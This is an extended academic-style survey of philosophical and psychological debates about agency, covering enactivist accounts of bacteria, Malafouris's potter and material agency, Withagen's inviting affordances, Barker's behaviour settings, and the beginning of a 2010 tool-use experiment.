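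In 1977 the biochemist Daniel Koshland proposed that the cell constantly makes and breaks down a regulator substance at slightly different rates. Changes in these rates make tumbling more or less frequent. Experience also plays a part, because some of the cell's receptors develop only when certain compounds are present around it. Like the cyclist approaching the van, the bacterium has to move to get the information that guides its movement.

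### Why sugar is food

This mechanism does not explain why reaching the sugar is good for the bacterium. Enactivists explain that through autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continuously produces its own parts and boundary. Varela and another biologist, Humberto Maturana, developed the idea in the 1970s.

A bacterium's enzymes make the molecules of its membrane, which would otherwise decay, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. Varela called such a system organizationally closed. Each process depends on other processes in the system and helps make them possible, and together they form a unit distinct from their surroundings. Maturana and Varela did not consider reproduction essential to being alive, so in their view a sterile mule is as much a living system as a bacterium that divides.

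An organizationally closed system still needs energy and materials from outside. According to Segundo-Ortin, enactivists think this need gives the bacterium a perspective on its surroundings, because the things it meets may help its self-production, harm it or make no difference. They call the ability to tell these things apart sense-making.

Sugar molecules would have the same structure if nothing had ever eaten them, but they would not be food. They are food for this bacterium because its metabolism can use them, while other chemicals in the same drop of water repel it or leave it unaffected. This is what enactivists mean when they say that an organism "brings forth" a meaningful world. An ecological psychologist could agree that sugar affords eating only to organisms that can digest it. Enactivists add that eating matters to the bacterium because it would otherwise cease to exist.

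### Better and worse

In 2005 the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that autopoiesis supplies only an all-or-nothing norm, because a system either continues to produce itself or does not. Suppose a bacterium needs a sugar concentration of at least 1 unit to survive. It stays alive at 3 units and at 10, so by this norm the two are equally good and the bacterium has no reason to swim from one to the other. The norm also ignores anything that does not affect the metabolism directly, such as a footprint that may lead a predator to prey.

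Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate itself in relation to the limits of its survival. An adaptive organism monitors changes in itself and its surroundings and responds to where they are heading. It can move from 3 units to 10, or turn back when the concentration is falling but still sufficient.

### The three conditions of 2009

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of agency with three conditions. Segundo-Ortin reports that they regarded each as necessary and all three together as sufficient:

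- **Individuality:** the system maintains itself as something distinct from its environment.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system can regulate its exchanges with the environment, starting some processes and resisting outside pressures when it needs to.
- **Normativity:** the system has goals of its own, by which its actions can succeed or fail.

| | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
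|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes: it continually rebuilds itself | Yes: it changes how often it tumbles | Yes, if survival is its own goal |
| Thermostat | No: a factory built it and it doesn't maintain itself | In a weak sense: it switches the heating on and off | No: a person chose the temperature |
| Muscle spasm | The person is an individual, but the spasm is not | Unclear: it may start inside the body, but the person doesn't regulate it | No: it can't succeed or fail |

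Interactional asymmetry distinguishes the bacterium from the thermostat less clearly than the other conditions do. A sceptic could say that chemistry determines when the bacterium tumbles, just as a mechanism determines when the thermostat switches on. So regulation can't mean freedom from physical causes. The bacterium differs because its regulation helps to maintain the bacterium itself, whereas a cold room doesn't harm the thermostat.

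Segundo-Ortin uses normativity to exclude trembles and spasms. Someone who reaches for a cup and knocks it over has failed, but a calf muscle that cramps has not failed at anything. The person with the cramp is still an agent, so the definition has to separate agents from other things and also separate an agent's actions from their other movements.

Davidson's climber is harder to deal with. His intention to drop the other man unnerves him, and his hand slips. The slip achieves the goal he had, so measured by that goal it succeeds. To exclude it, enactivists would have to apply the asymmetry condition to the movement itself and say that he was not regulating his grip when it slipped. This is plausible, though it requires an account of what it takes to regulate a particular movement. (Researchers have since applied the three conditions to language models too.)

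### Whether a bacterium has goals

The normativity condition assumes that living things have goals whether or not anyone attributes goals to them. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett traces enactivists' interest in such goals to a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela. Inspired by the philosopher Hans Jonas, Weber and Varela interpreted autopoiesis as purposeful. Di Paolo and his colleagues then led the work on norms.

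Critics doubt that self-production is enough. García-Valdecasas argues that autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction's products speed up that reaction, has the defining features of autopoiesis, although it is neither alive nor purposeful. Enactivists could reply that a reaction in a beaker does not make its own boundary. This reply works only if making a boundary gives a system goals, and it isn't obvious why it should.

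Some non-living structures behave as if they were trying to survive. When metal beads lie in a thin layer of oil under a high voltage, they link up into branching trees, which repair themselves when damaged and move towards sources of charge. But these movements also tend to increase how fast the system dissipates energy. If that tendency explains the movements, we don't have to attribute a goal of survival to the trees.

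Having a norm is also different from following it. Carbon monoxide is deadly to people, so there is a clear sense in which they ought to avoid it. But they can't see or smell it, so someone who happens to leave the room in time has not been guided by the danger. A bacterium's swimming could be similarly accidental if the machinery that controls it were not connected to the processes that keep the cell alive. Enactivists have recognised this problem in their own computer models, and suggest that the processes that establish a norm must affect the behaviour that complies with it.

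A bacterium could meet this requirement without detecting how close it is to death. More sugar usually means a better chance of survival, so the sugar gradient can stand in for what is good for the cell. The cell's self-maintenance would have to create and sustain this connection, and biologists can look for evidence of it by checking whether changes in a cell's metabolism alter how it swims.

Even this would not satisfy critics who think norms depend on social life. In *Enactivism, action and normativity*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) use Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to criticise enactivists' attempt to explain norms without appealing to social life. Wittgenstein held that following a rule must differ from merely thinking that one is following it. In a community, other people can point out the difference, but a bacterium has no one to correct it. An enactivist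 could answer that death provides a standard independent of what the bacterium does. This shows that some movements are worse for the cell than others, but not yet that the worse ones are *mistakes*.

The evidence therefore supports individuality and some form of self-regulation in bacteria better than it supports goals. Those two properties would still distinguish bacteria from thermostats in a principled way, but they do not by themselves show that bacteria are agents.

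### Habits that sustain themselves

Even if survival gives bacteria their goals, it can't be the source of every human goal. An agent with only biological norms would never take up smoking or care about anything that didn't affect its survival. In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran proposed a second kind of agency, sensorimotor agency. They held that ways of perceiving and moving can sustain themselves somewhat as a cell's processes do.

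Their basic unit is the sensorimotor scheme, an organised pattern of perceiving and moving that a person uses for a task. In Segundo-Ortin's example, a cook slicing a courgette has to watch the distance between the knife and her fingers while smelling whether the onion in the pan is burning. At first she does both clumsily. With practice the two activities fit together, and she will tend to do them the same way next time.

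A scheme becomes a habit when it depends on being exercised. Each use strengthens the bodily and neural structures that support it, which makes further use more likely. Without use, these structures decay. Carrying out one scheme can also make another easier or prevent it. Over time, schemes form a network that gives each person a characteristic style of acting. On this theory, the network has its own norm, to remain coherent, and people often prefer a familiar way of doing something to an equally effective alternative.

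This deals with smoking and nail-biting better than Reed's theory did, because a habit can sustain itself while it harms the body. Enactivists also reject the old picture of a habit as a rigid, automatic response to a cue. A practised cook, for example, can adapt her routine to a different kitchen.

The comparison with a living cell is limited because a bacterium ceases to exist when its self-production stops for good, while a person who gives up smoking survives and can take up another habit. The person is therefore a better candidate for the agent than any of her habits. Enactivists could say that the whole network is the individual, since nobody loses all her ways of acting at once and carries on as before. They would then need to explain how the network relates to the living body that eats, sleeps and supports it. Segundo-Ortin himself says that the enactive theory of how schemes develop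 needs further work and testing.

### Agency as a property of a relation

Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran hold that schemes by their nature include both the body and its environment, rather than being something a body possesses. Slicing, for example, takes a knife and something to slice. They conclude that agency is "a property of a *relation*" between a system and its surroundings.

The claim that agency is a relation between organism and environment appears to conflict with interactional asymmetry, which requires the agent to regulate its exchanges with the environment. The two are compatible if the relation is one-sided. Ownership, for example, is a relation between a person and a house, but only the person owns anything. Agency could likewise be a relation in which only the organism acts, on or with its surroundings.

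The asymmetry condition counts against treating organism and environment together as the agent. An agent must regulate its exchanges with an environment, so the two together would need a further environment of their own. In 2019 Di Paolo wrote of conditions "surrounding the agent", which places them outside it, although he insisted that these conditions are also active. Other enactivists have used the same asymmetry to deny that materials such as clay are agents.

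A scheme can include the environment without showing that agency belongs to the relation between organism and environment. An activity can require both a person and her surroundings even though only the person acts, as when she climbs stairs.

Segundo-Ortin accepts that agency is a property of the relation between organism and environment, and argues that information the organism can detect directly makes this relation possible. In 2018 the philosophers Edward Baggs and Anthony Chemero suggested taking an account of the agent from enactivism and an account of the environment from ecological psychology. Segundo-Ortin thinks the two accounts must be connected more closely, because schemes depend on the surroundings and enactivists have not explained how an organism gets access to those surroundings. He uses Gibson's concept of information to explain this access. The cook can carry out her scheme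 because the smell in the air is specific to burning onion, and she improves by learning to notice it.

Combining the two theories lets ecological psychologists explain why two people in the same kitchen act on different affordances, since their histories have left them with different habits. It also gives enactivists methods for finding out which patterns guide a skilled action. Segundo-Ortin suggests that people absorb their community's norms as they learn schemes from one another, but he leaves open whether the theory can explain group action and long-term planning. The information itself, however, has no bearing on who acts. The smell of burning guides the cook because she is already cooking, just as the optical ratio for time to contact guides a cyclist who is already riding.

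### Construction and sensation

Ecological psychologists and enactivists both claim to respect the mutuality of organism and environment, but each school has accused the other of violating it. Varela, Thompson and Rosch complained that Gibson built his theory of perception almost entirely from the environment. In 2016 the ecological psychologists Martin Fultot, Lin Nie and Claudia Carello objected that enactivists claim the organism constructs a meaningful world for itself.

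McGann, an enactivist himself, admits in *Convergently Emergent* (2020) that enactivists have said little about the environment. He cites Di Paolo's reply that they have not done this work *yet*, and denies that the omission is fatal to their principles. Segundo-Ortin responds more directly to the charge that sense-making creates private meanings. On the definition that Di Paolo and his colleagues gave in 2018, sense-making picks out what in the environment matters to the organism. This definition fits the main example well, since the bacterium creates neither the sugar nor the gradient.

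The ecological psychologists Read and Szokolszky raise a different objection, that enactivists base perception on sensation. They trace this to Maturana's research on frogs around 1960, in which he and his colleagues described the retina as doing the first step in analyzing an image. Maturana and Varela later attributed a frog's ability to catch a fly to a correlation between the place on the retina that the fly disturbs and the muscles that move the tongue. In Read and Szokolszky's view, this explanation starts with activity in sensory cells and then links it to movement, and later enactivists kept the same starting point.

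Gibson had denied that animals perceive by first having sensations and then processing them. An ox uses its eyes to see its surroundings. It does not see the tiny upside-down picture on its retina, which a person can see by peeling the back off a slaughtered ox's eye. Read and Szokolszky also mention the polar planimeter, an instrument that measures the area of a shape when someone traces its outline, without first measuring length or width. An animal might similarly detect a complex pattern without first registering simpler elements and combining them.

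They describe the bacterium in the same way. It perceives a change in concentration over time, and its internal chemistry supports this perception but is not the perception itself. They also object to the enactivist term "coupling" because it suggests that organism and environment are separate things that need to be joined. Their idea of mutuality starts with a single activity, in which scientists can then distinguish organism from environment. They conclude that the two schools can learn from each other but can't merge.

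The charge of relying on sensation fits the early work on frogs better than it fits the theory of 2017. A sensorimotor scheme includes the knife, the courgette and the cook's continuing movements, so it is more than a signal from a receptor to a muscle. But Segundo-Ortin's proposal suggests the objection has some force. He argues that without information specific to the environment, the enactivist again has to explain how an organism gets access to the world from ambiguous stimulation.

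The dispute makes little difference to which thing counts as the agent. Both schools can accept the same account of runs and tumbles, and both attribute the swimming to the whole organism. Read and Szokolszky worry that enactivists talk too readily of systems, a word that covers non-living things as well as cells and societies. They hold that animate organisms start their own actions, while a plant only grows, however adaptively. (In 2024 they added that enactivists ascribe agency to embodied minds.) But it is not entirely clear which organisms they count as animate. They write that even a single-celled organism perceives and acts, yet elsewhere in the same paper they equate the animate with animals and humans, which excludes *E. coli*.

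### The lived body

Popova and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology*, think that ecological psychologists have neglected how it feels to act. Gibson had shown that people see their own movements, but ecological psychologists treated this mainly as a means of guiding action. Popova and Rączaszek-Leonardi draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view. Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty distinguished the body as a physical object, which a doctor can examine, from the lived body, which a person experiences as her own and can move at will. Popova and Rączaszek-Leonardi describe the lived body as a centre of both agency and experience.

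Merleau-Ponty described touching his left hand with his right. The left hand at first feels like a physical thing, but can then begin to feel the right hand. Read and Szokolszky redescribe this as one hand touching and the other being touched, while the person sees and feels both. Their version identifies the hand that moved but leaves out the change Merleau-Ponty found extraordinary, which can occur without either hand moving further. This supports Popova and Rączaszek-Leonardi's view that a description of movement and information can miss part of what it is to have a body. Heras-Escribano, López-Silva and Lobo (2025), in *Lived experience and the naturalization of bodily experience*, disagree that ecological psychology is at a disadvantage here and argue that it is well placed to make sense of bodily experience.

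If agency requires a lived body, then bacteria, the enactivists' simplest example of an agent, may not be agents. Popova and Rączaszek-Leonardi regard biological self-organization and lived experience as equally important to enactivism, but the two need not occur together. A bacterium organizes itself, but few people suppose that it feels itself swim.

### Agency across bodies

McGann credits enactivists with showing that agency takes many forms, but thinks cognitive science still lacks a systematic account of how they relate. The enactivist Fred Cummins studied joint speech, in which people say the same words at the same time, as in prayers, protests and football crowds. People do this with little apparent effort, on occasions that matter to them as a group. McGann takes such cases to show that some of the values that move a person to act arise in processes that span several bodies, and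 that these values may conflict with the person's others. He warns against treating every such process as just another individual skill.

McGann finds a model in the work of Roger Barker, a psychologist whose team observed everyday life in a small Kansas town in the 1950s and 1960s. Barker found that people's behaviour generally fits the setting they are in, such as a lesson or a church service. He described people as a medium on which the setting imposes its pattern. McGann illustrates the idea with Lego bricks, which are rigid individually but can form many shapes when there are 500 of them.

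A weekly church service comes closer than a staircase to meeting the 2009 conditions for agency. It continues from year to year because people keep taking part, and they may quieten anyone who disrupts it. But the people do the quietening, and they could be several agents coordinating with one another. To show that the service is also an agent, an enactivist would need to find something that the service regulates and its members do not, and a goal that belongs to the service rather than to them. McGann does not claim to have shown this, but proposes that researchers first look for patterns in the whole system of agent and environment, without deciding in advance which part of it acts.

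## 2008 to 2023: affordances and things are given a share in agency

In 2008 the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris examined a potter at work and concluded that the potter does not make the pot alone. Over the next fifteen years, other researchers gave more weight to the pull of objects, the pressure of social situations and the places where people gather. Some located agency outside the person. Others only explained the person's actions differently, although their language can make the two positions hard to tell apart.

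### The potter, the wheel and the clay

*At the Potter's Wheel* (Malafouris, 2008) begins with a potter centring a lump of clay on a turning wheel. Her fingers press on the clay, feel how it resists and adjust almost at once. Potters can show someone how to do this, but they usually have little to say when asked how they decided how hard to grip. Malafouris thinks that anyone who answers that the brain decided and the fingers obeyed has already assumed an answer to who made the pot.

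He borrows a comparison from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. A man fells a tree with an axe, and the shape of each cut guides his next stroke. The tree, the man's eyes, brain and muscles, and the axe form a circuit that corrects each stroke. Bateson thought that only this whole circuit had the characteristics of a mind, although the man says that he cut down the tree.

Malafouris then tries to show that no single component is the author of the pot. He takes agency to be about causes, so asking who made the pot means asking who or what caused its making. To challenge the obvious answer, the potter's conscious intention, he cites the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who recorded people's brain activity as they made voluntary movements and asked when they had become aware of intending to move. An electrical change in the brain called the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before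 the muscles became active, but people reported an intention only about 200 milliseconds before. If pottery works in the same way, the potter's brain is preparing to press the clay about a third of a second before she is aware of intending to. Libet suggested that people could still veto the movement in the remaining time, but Malafouris replies that an unconscious process might precede the veto as well.

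Malafouris next uses the philosopher John Searle's distinction between prior intentions and intentions in action. A prior intention comes before the action, as when someone decides over breakfast to make a jug. An intention in action exists only in the doing, and people do many things on purpose without deciding on them beforehand. Malafouris argues that only intentions in action matter for agency, because a prior intention has no effect on the world until someone acts on it.

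Searle also held that people can form intentions only if they have what he called the Background, a set of skills and habits that are not themselves representations. A potter, for example, could not intend to throw a jug without some sense of how clay behaves. Searle located these skills in brains and bodies, but Malafouris extends the Background to include the clay, the wheel and the shapes of existing pots. If an intention consists partly of such things, it isn't the potter's alone, so it is no reason to call her the only agent. Malafouris concludes that agency and intentionality are "the properties of material engagement", not of people or things.

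Malafouris illustrates this conclusion with two robots, Elsie and Elmer, built by the neurophysiologist Grey Walter. They could only approach a light and back away from obstacles, yet in a room with lights and furniture they moved in complex ways that their circuits alone did not determine. Malafouris sees a similar interaction between potter and clay and calls them "equal partners". He means that nobody can separate cause from effect within the loop, not that the two are alike or that neither ever leads. He admits that the comparison leaves out much of what it is to be human, but denies that what it leaves out matters to being an agent.

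Libet's results, even taken at face value, don't support this conclusion. They separate the start of a movement from the person's awareness of it, but the preparation still takes place in the potter's own brain, so the timings are no reason to attribute a share of the agency to the clay. The extension of the Background treats what agency depends on as part of it, the same step that Adams and Aizawa criticised in the case of Otto's notebook. Malafouris adds that a child learns what doors do by opening them, before she can form an intention about opening one. This may well be true, but the child is already acting when she pushes the door.

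Malafouris also appeals to how making pottery feels. Experienced potters often report that they always feel the hands on the clay are their own, but only sometimes feel that they are the ones moving them. Psychologists call these feelings the sense of ownership and the sense of agency. But Malafouris warns that a sense of agency is not the same as agency. The psychologist Daniel Wegner imagined someone who always happened to think of a tree branch just before the wind moved it, and who would come to feel that she was moving it. Conversely, a potter absorbed in her work may lose the feeling of agency and still be the one shaping the pot.

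Suppose a pot cracks as it dries because the clay was too porous. Malafouris asks who is to blame, and suggests that the link between the potter's choice of clay and the crack is less direct than it looks. The porosity certainly helps explain the crack, but we don't blame the clay. If the potter could not have known about the porosity, we excuse her and perhaps blame the merchant who sold her the clay.

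The chapter contains two accounts of who or what acts. In the first, agency belongs to the activity as a whole and to none of the participants. In the second, it passes back and forth to whichever component is dominant, so that the potter can briefly become an extension of a material agent. The second account therefore makes the clay an agent while it is dominant, which the first rules out. Both deny that the potter alone is the agent, so Malafouris is making a claim about who acts, not merely about what a good explanation should mention. His evidence supports the more modest claim that nobody can explain the shape of the pot without following hands, wheel and clay from moment to moment. When the wall of a pot begins to wobble, only the potter does anything to save it, by easing her fingers.

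Malafouris takes his definition of an agent from Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, whose actor-network theory describes people and things in the same terms, as members of networks. In 1981 they defined an agent as "any element which bends space around itself", makes other elements depend on it and translates their will into its own language. This is the broadest view of agency in the dispute. A speed bump seems to qualify, since it slows drivers down whether or not they care about the children in the street. But an agent can translate a will only if something in the network already wants something, and the definition doesn't explain what wanting involves.

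### Active materials and agents

In *Toward an Enactive Conception of Productive Practices* (2023), the enactivists Di Paolo, Lawler and Vaccari join Malafouris in rejecting hylomorphism, the idea that a maker first forms a plan and then imposes it on passive matter. But they object that he gives no general way to tell whether a material is part of an agent's activity or merely active. One could even read "material agency" as trivially true, since every agent consists of matter. They also ask why agency never appears without a human being in his examples.

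They think the problem comes from treating agency as a matter of causes. A body and its surroundings affect each other, so causal influence can't be used to identify the agent. They instead look at how the processes are organized and apply the three enactivist conditions of 2009, which require a system to maintain itself as an individual, regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, and have norms of its own.

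Their example of a material that falls short of agency is lime mortar, which conservators still make by traditional methods to repair old buildings. A worker burns limestone slowly for several hours and then adds water. The lime reacts with it, giving off heat for several more hours until it becomes a thick putty. People intervene at a few moments, and the rest happens through heat and chemical reactions. If agency belonged to whatever dominated the process, lime would be the agent for most of the day. But lime does not maintain itself, and it makes no difference to the lime whether the putty turns out well. The skill lies in setting up the right conditions and noticing when the process goes wrong, and it belongs mostly to the worker.

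Di Paolo and colleagues contrast the mortar with the living bridges of the Khasi people in Meghalaya, in north-east India. The Khasi guide the aerial roots of trees across forest streams, and roots that meet can graft onto each other. The builders place stones on the roots to create tension, which makes the structure grow stronger where it needs to. A bridge takes years to form and may last for hundreds. It keeps renewing itself and resists parasites and rot, so the builders must work with a structure that responds to them. They regard this as a clear case of non-human agency.

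The mortar is a better example of their point than the bridge. They write that the bridge itself meets the conditions for agency, but the bridge is part of a tree, and it's the tree that maintains itself. Whether the tree acts is also disputed, since Read and Szokolszky deny that plants do. Even if the tree does act, crossing the stream is the people's goal, not the tree's.

Enactivists also argue that the potter can remain the agent when the clay guides her movements, because an agent can submit to outside forces and still regulate what happens. A soaring bird lets the wind carry it and controls its flight through small changes in how its body meets the air. A patient can hold back her usual reactions so that a physiotherapist can move her arm. A potter may follow the clay in the same way, since she is the one letting it move her hands.

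The agent can still extend beyond the skin. People who become skilled with a tool may incorporate it, making it part of the acting system and not just a condition of its activity. Someone practised with a white cane feels the ground at the cane's tip, not the handle in her palm. Di Paolo and colleagues use Herbert Simon's idea of decomposability to distinguish incorporation from mere use. A system is decomposable if it has a part whose way of working doesn't depend strongly on its relations with the other parts, and if the other parts don't depend strongly on it. A computer chip performs different calculations at different times but works in the same way throughout, so to that extent it is separable. If it overheats, however, its surroundings have changed how it works.

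Potters' wheels could fall on either side of this line. An electric wheel that holds its speed however hard the potter presses is easy to separate from her. A kick wheel slows under the pressure of her hands, and she has to drive it with her foot while she shapes the clay, so how she works and how the wheel moves depend on each other.

Being hard to decompose is not enough for agency. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can affect each other so strongly that neither's motion makes sense alone, and neither of them acts. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore add that the whole must meet the three conditions for agency "on the whole, and not merely derivatively". They expect an expert and her tool to be less decomposable than a novice and hers, and they call the expert and tool together an extended agent. They also suggest that an organization combining production, training and trade may operate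 as an agency that no member controls. (They think it conceivable that some artificial systems could meet the conditions too.)

This test is more precise than any Malafouris provides, but it doesn't fully settle the potter's case. The potter, wheel and clay may be hard to decompose while the pot is taking shape, but the arrangement keeps going because the potter eats, repairs the wheel and fetches more clay. If this means that the whole maintains itself only derivatively, the potter is the agent, and the wheel is perhaps part of her. A critic could also doubt that strong mutual influence, even of this kind, ever makes one thing part of another. And if the test succeeds, the result is a single agent with wider boundaries, like Clark and Chalmers's larger Otto.

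### Affordances that attract and repel

Meanwhile, ecological psychologists were reconsidering how surroundings influence behaviour. Gibson had described affordances as possibilities that an animal is free to act on or not. But a person doesn't experience all the possibilities around her in the same way. She could leave a ground-floor room by the door or the window, but she will normally feel no pull towards the window.

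In *Affordances can invite behavior* (2012), Rob Withagen and colleagues argued that some affordances invite action, meaning that they attract or repel an animal as well as being available to it. They drew on phenomenology, and on architecture and industrial design, where designers can make one use of an object more likely by making it easier to notice. Whether an affordance invites someone depends on her abilities, her culture, her past and the evolution of her species. Gibson had left the attraction of Koffka's postbox out of his account of affordances, but Withagen and his colleagues made such attractions central to explaining what people do.

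In 2017, Withagen and two colleagues defined agency as "the animal's capacity to modulate the coupling strength with these affordances", a definition that Segundo-Ortin quotes. This suggests that agency belongs to the animal, although talk of invitations might suggest that the environment takes part in the action. For example, a woman is writing at a desk, and the phone beside her invites her to pick it up. She can weaken its influence by turning it face down, putting it in another room or concentrating harder on her sentence. Critics have called this a distributed view of agency. It distributes the explanation of her behaviour, which now includes the phone, her habits and the culture that taught her to answer messages quickly, but the capacity to modulate these influences belongs to her.

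Segundo-Ortin objects first that invitations, like other affordances, don't cause behaviour, since the woman can leave her phone alone. A theory of agency has to explain how she changes the strength of the phone's influence on her, but the definition only names this capacity. His second objection is that invitations presuppose an agent. Withagen and his colleagues held that an affordance can invite only an animal that perceives it, and that perceiving it requires active exploration. But an animal that explores and directs its attention is already an agent. Dings, in *Understanding phenomenological differences in how affordances solicit action*, gives this objection some support by arguing that an affordance solicits action only if it is relevant to the agent's concerns, which means that those concerns must also exist before the invitation does.

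The objection about causes is fair, and it resembles the complaint that Reed never explained why one perception–action cycle prevails over others. The objection that invitations presuppose an agent is serious only if invitations are meant to explain what makes an animal an agent. Withagen could answer that they explain why an animal that is already an agent does one thing rather than another. Segundo-Ortin accepts that invitations may help to explain actions people perform without reflection.

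Withagen's later work fits this more limited role. His 2022 book *Affective Gibsonian Psychology* distinguished fairly sharply between affordances and invitations, and *The Field of Invitations* (Withagen, 2023) developed the distinction further. The concept of affordances describes what is valuable in an animal's surroundings, which helps psychologists judge whether its behaviour is adaptive or appropriate. To explain everyday behaviour, psychologists also need to describe the field of invitations, because the world is always affecting and moving people.

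The distinction helps with smoking, which Reed had trouble explaining. A cigarette affords a smoker something harmful, yet strongly invites her to smoke it. Psychologists can accept both facts without having to find a hidden way in which smoking is adaptive. They still need to explain how smokers sometimes resist.

### Whether situations push people around

*Situated agency* (Weichold, 2018) takes up the worry that people may act less than they think if their surroundings attract and repel them in this way. Psychologists have reported that finding a dime, being influenced by an authority figure or having food within easy reach can strongly affect behaviour. Weichold asks whether such findings threaten the classical conception of agency, and whether people are passively pushed around by situations. He proposes thinking of action as a constant interaction between agential and environmental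 factors.

The findings cast doubt on the idea that people act only for reasons they know about, but they don't remove the difference between acting and being moved. Someone who takes a biscuit because the bowl is close still reaches for it, while someone shoved into the table by a crowd does not. The bowl's position helps explain why the first person took the biscuit, even if she denies that it made any difference. But describing action as an interaction of agential and environmental factors doesn't explain what makes a factor agential, which is the question in dispute.

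Barker's research in Kansas suggests that the influence of situations goes well beyond stray coins and biscuits. *Agency in Behavior Settings*, by Segundo-Ortin and Kalis, describes how Barker and Herbert Wright opened a field station in 1947 and recorded children's behaviour throughout the day in the town of Oskaloosa. They expected social stimuli, such as a call from a parent or a friend, to set off each episode, but they found none that predicted behaviour reliably. Place was a better predictor, because different children in the same place behaved more alike than a single child did in different places.

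Suppose that in ten minutes Ann speaks twice in an arithmetic class and 30 times at a basketball game, while Ben speaks four times in the class and 26 times at the game. An observer who knows only that a child is in the class can narrow the number of times the child speaks to between two and four, but an observer who knows only that the child is Ann can't tell whether the number is two or 30.

Barker called such places behaviour settings. Each combines a standing pattern of behaviour with the physical surroundings that fit it, so a shop is a setting only while people use it as a shop. One person can often replace another, as when a different teacher takes the class. Participants sometimes correct people who depart from the pattern, but often people correct themselves.

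In 2014, McGann concluded from the influence of situations that agency extends beyond the organism and is, in words quoted by Segundo-Ortin and Kalis, "distributed through the physical, and particularly the social, environment". This makes the situation, rather than the person, the bearer of agency. Barker's results show that the place predicts many aspects of children's behaviour, but they don't require McGann's conclusion, because it is still the child who answers a question in class.

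The psychologist Harry Heft, who admired Barker's work, thought it had left the individual out. A description of a setting doesn't predict what a particular person will do, and it can't explain why people enter, leave, change or create settings to suit their goals. Heft defined agency as a person's selective control over which affordances she perceives and acts on. He then had to explain how someone could have this control inside a setting that partly coerces her.

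Heft argued that individual agency emerges within a wider system. He relied on Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, which describes how an airliner's crew and cockpit instruments together keep track of safe landing speeds. Segundo-Ortin and Kalis reply that the crew already includes agents, since a pilot can follow the standard procedure or improvise another way of working out the speeds. A theory of what agents can do together therefore can't also explain what an agent is. Heft also used dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. But the same mathematics applies to hurricanes and pendulums, so it can't distinguish agents from other systems either.

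Segundo-Ortin and Kalis propose instead that agency is a set of capacities that belong to the individual, though people can acquire some of them only from others. They follow the philosopher Victoria McGeer, who argues that when people talk about each other's beliefs and desires, they are mainly regulating one another. She calls this mindshaping. For example, a parent might tell a child that if she says she wants a sandwich, she should eat it. The child learns what wanting something commits her to and later holds herself to the same standard.

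She also learns to form explicit intentions and use them to plan. In one of Segundo-Ortin and Kalis's examples, Louise intends to go to the consulate tomorrow to renew her visa. She has to check the train times, arrange to be absent from work and reach the station on time, and her intention connects these small actions to a distant goal. This account fills part of the gap in Reed's theory because it suggests one way a person comes to act on some affordances and not others, though Segundo-Ortin and Kalis recognise that it does so only for human beings.

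They argue that the norms involved belong to particular settings. Thinking like a rugby player makes sense on a rugby pitch, where there are rules, a ball and other players, and almost nowhere else. Settings make some actions possible and also limit what people do. The limits are never absolute, because people ignore or criticise norms, and when others object, they apologise or offer excuses. Apologies and excuses are good evidence that the individual is the one who acts, since a player who apologises for a late tackle is treating the tackle as something she did.

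Segundo-Ortin and Kalis also hold that social practices *partly constitute* these capacities. This need not mean that the setting shares in agency, because parts of a capacity can lie outside the person who has it. For example, a citizen's power to vote consists partly of laws, ballot papers and the officials who count them, but the citizen casts the vote.

The psychologist Bert Hodges argued in 2023 that values define agency. This would make standards even more important than they are for Segundo-Ortin and Kalis, but it doesn't by itself decide who acts. Honesty may be the standard by which a witness's testimony succeeds or fails, and she may care about it more than anything she stands to gain, but she is still the one who testifies. To show that agency extends beyond the witness, one would have to show that honesty does something besides guiding her and making her testimony better or worse.

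### An active environment

Cristian Saborido and Manuel Heras-Escribano argued in 2023 that the environment has an active role. How much follows from this depends on what "active" means, as farming illustrates. In *Conceptualizing the Environment in a Time of Ecological Collapse* (2024), Withagen, van der Kamp and Woods want ecological psychologists to describe the environment both in terms of affordances and as the ecosystem on which those affordances depend. When a farmer ploughs a pasture, the ground affords sowing, but the plough also disrupts life in the soil. Pesticide protects the crop but kills insects that would have pollinated the apple trees and fed the birds. The bird population shrinks, and in later years the farmer uses more pesticide, which damages the soil further.

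They cite research that found total insect biomass in German nature protection areas fell by more than 75 per cent over 27 years. Psychologists who described only what the land affords the farmer would miss such effects and might come to treat the environment as a stock of resources. The environment is active in the sense that what the farmer does this year changes what the land will afford her in ten years, through processes she neither controls nor fully understands.

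But the lime in the mortar is also active, and it is not an agent. Some members of an ecosystem act, such as birds searching for insects, but the ecosystem as a whole would have to meet the conditions for agency separately. Withagen and his colleagues don't claim that it does. They want the idea of an ecosystem to remind people of their responsibility to change how they live, and they don't assign that responsibility to the soil or the insects.

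## 2010 to 2023: experiments on organisms coupled to their surroundings

A potter and her wheel may work as one system while she shapes a pot. Whether they do is partly a question of fact, and since 2010 several groups of researchers have tried to settle such questions by measurement. They recorded adults using tools, infants learning to move a toy, and bean shoots growing near a pole, and looked in each case for patterns of movement that would be hard to explain if the organism and its surroundings worked separately.

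### A faulty computer mouse

Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, started from an observation by the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Someone driving nails normally attends to what she is building and hardly notices the hammer, which is then "ready-to-hand". If the hammer is too heavy, it becomes "unready-to-hand" and she has to attend to it. Supporters of extended cognition add that a tool is part of the cognitive system while it works smoothly and stops being part of it when it fails.

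Six students played a computer game in which a dot moved away from the mouse pointer. They had to keep the dot near the centre of the screen while counting backwards aloud in threes. Controlling the dot was like balancing a pole on a fingertip. Each trial lasted a minute. About halfway through, the pointer jumped around at random for three seconds near where the mouse should have put it. A marker on one finger recorded how the hand moved.

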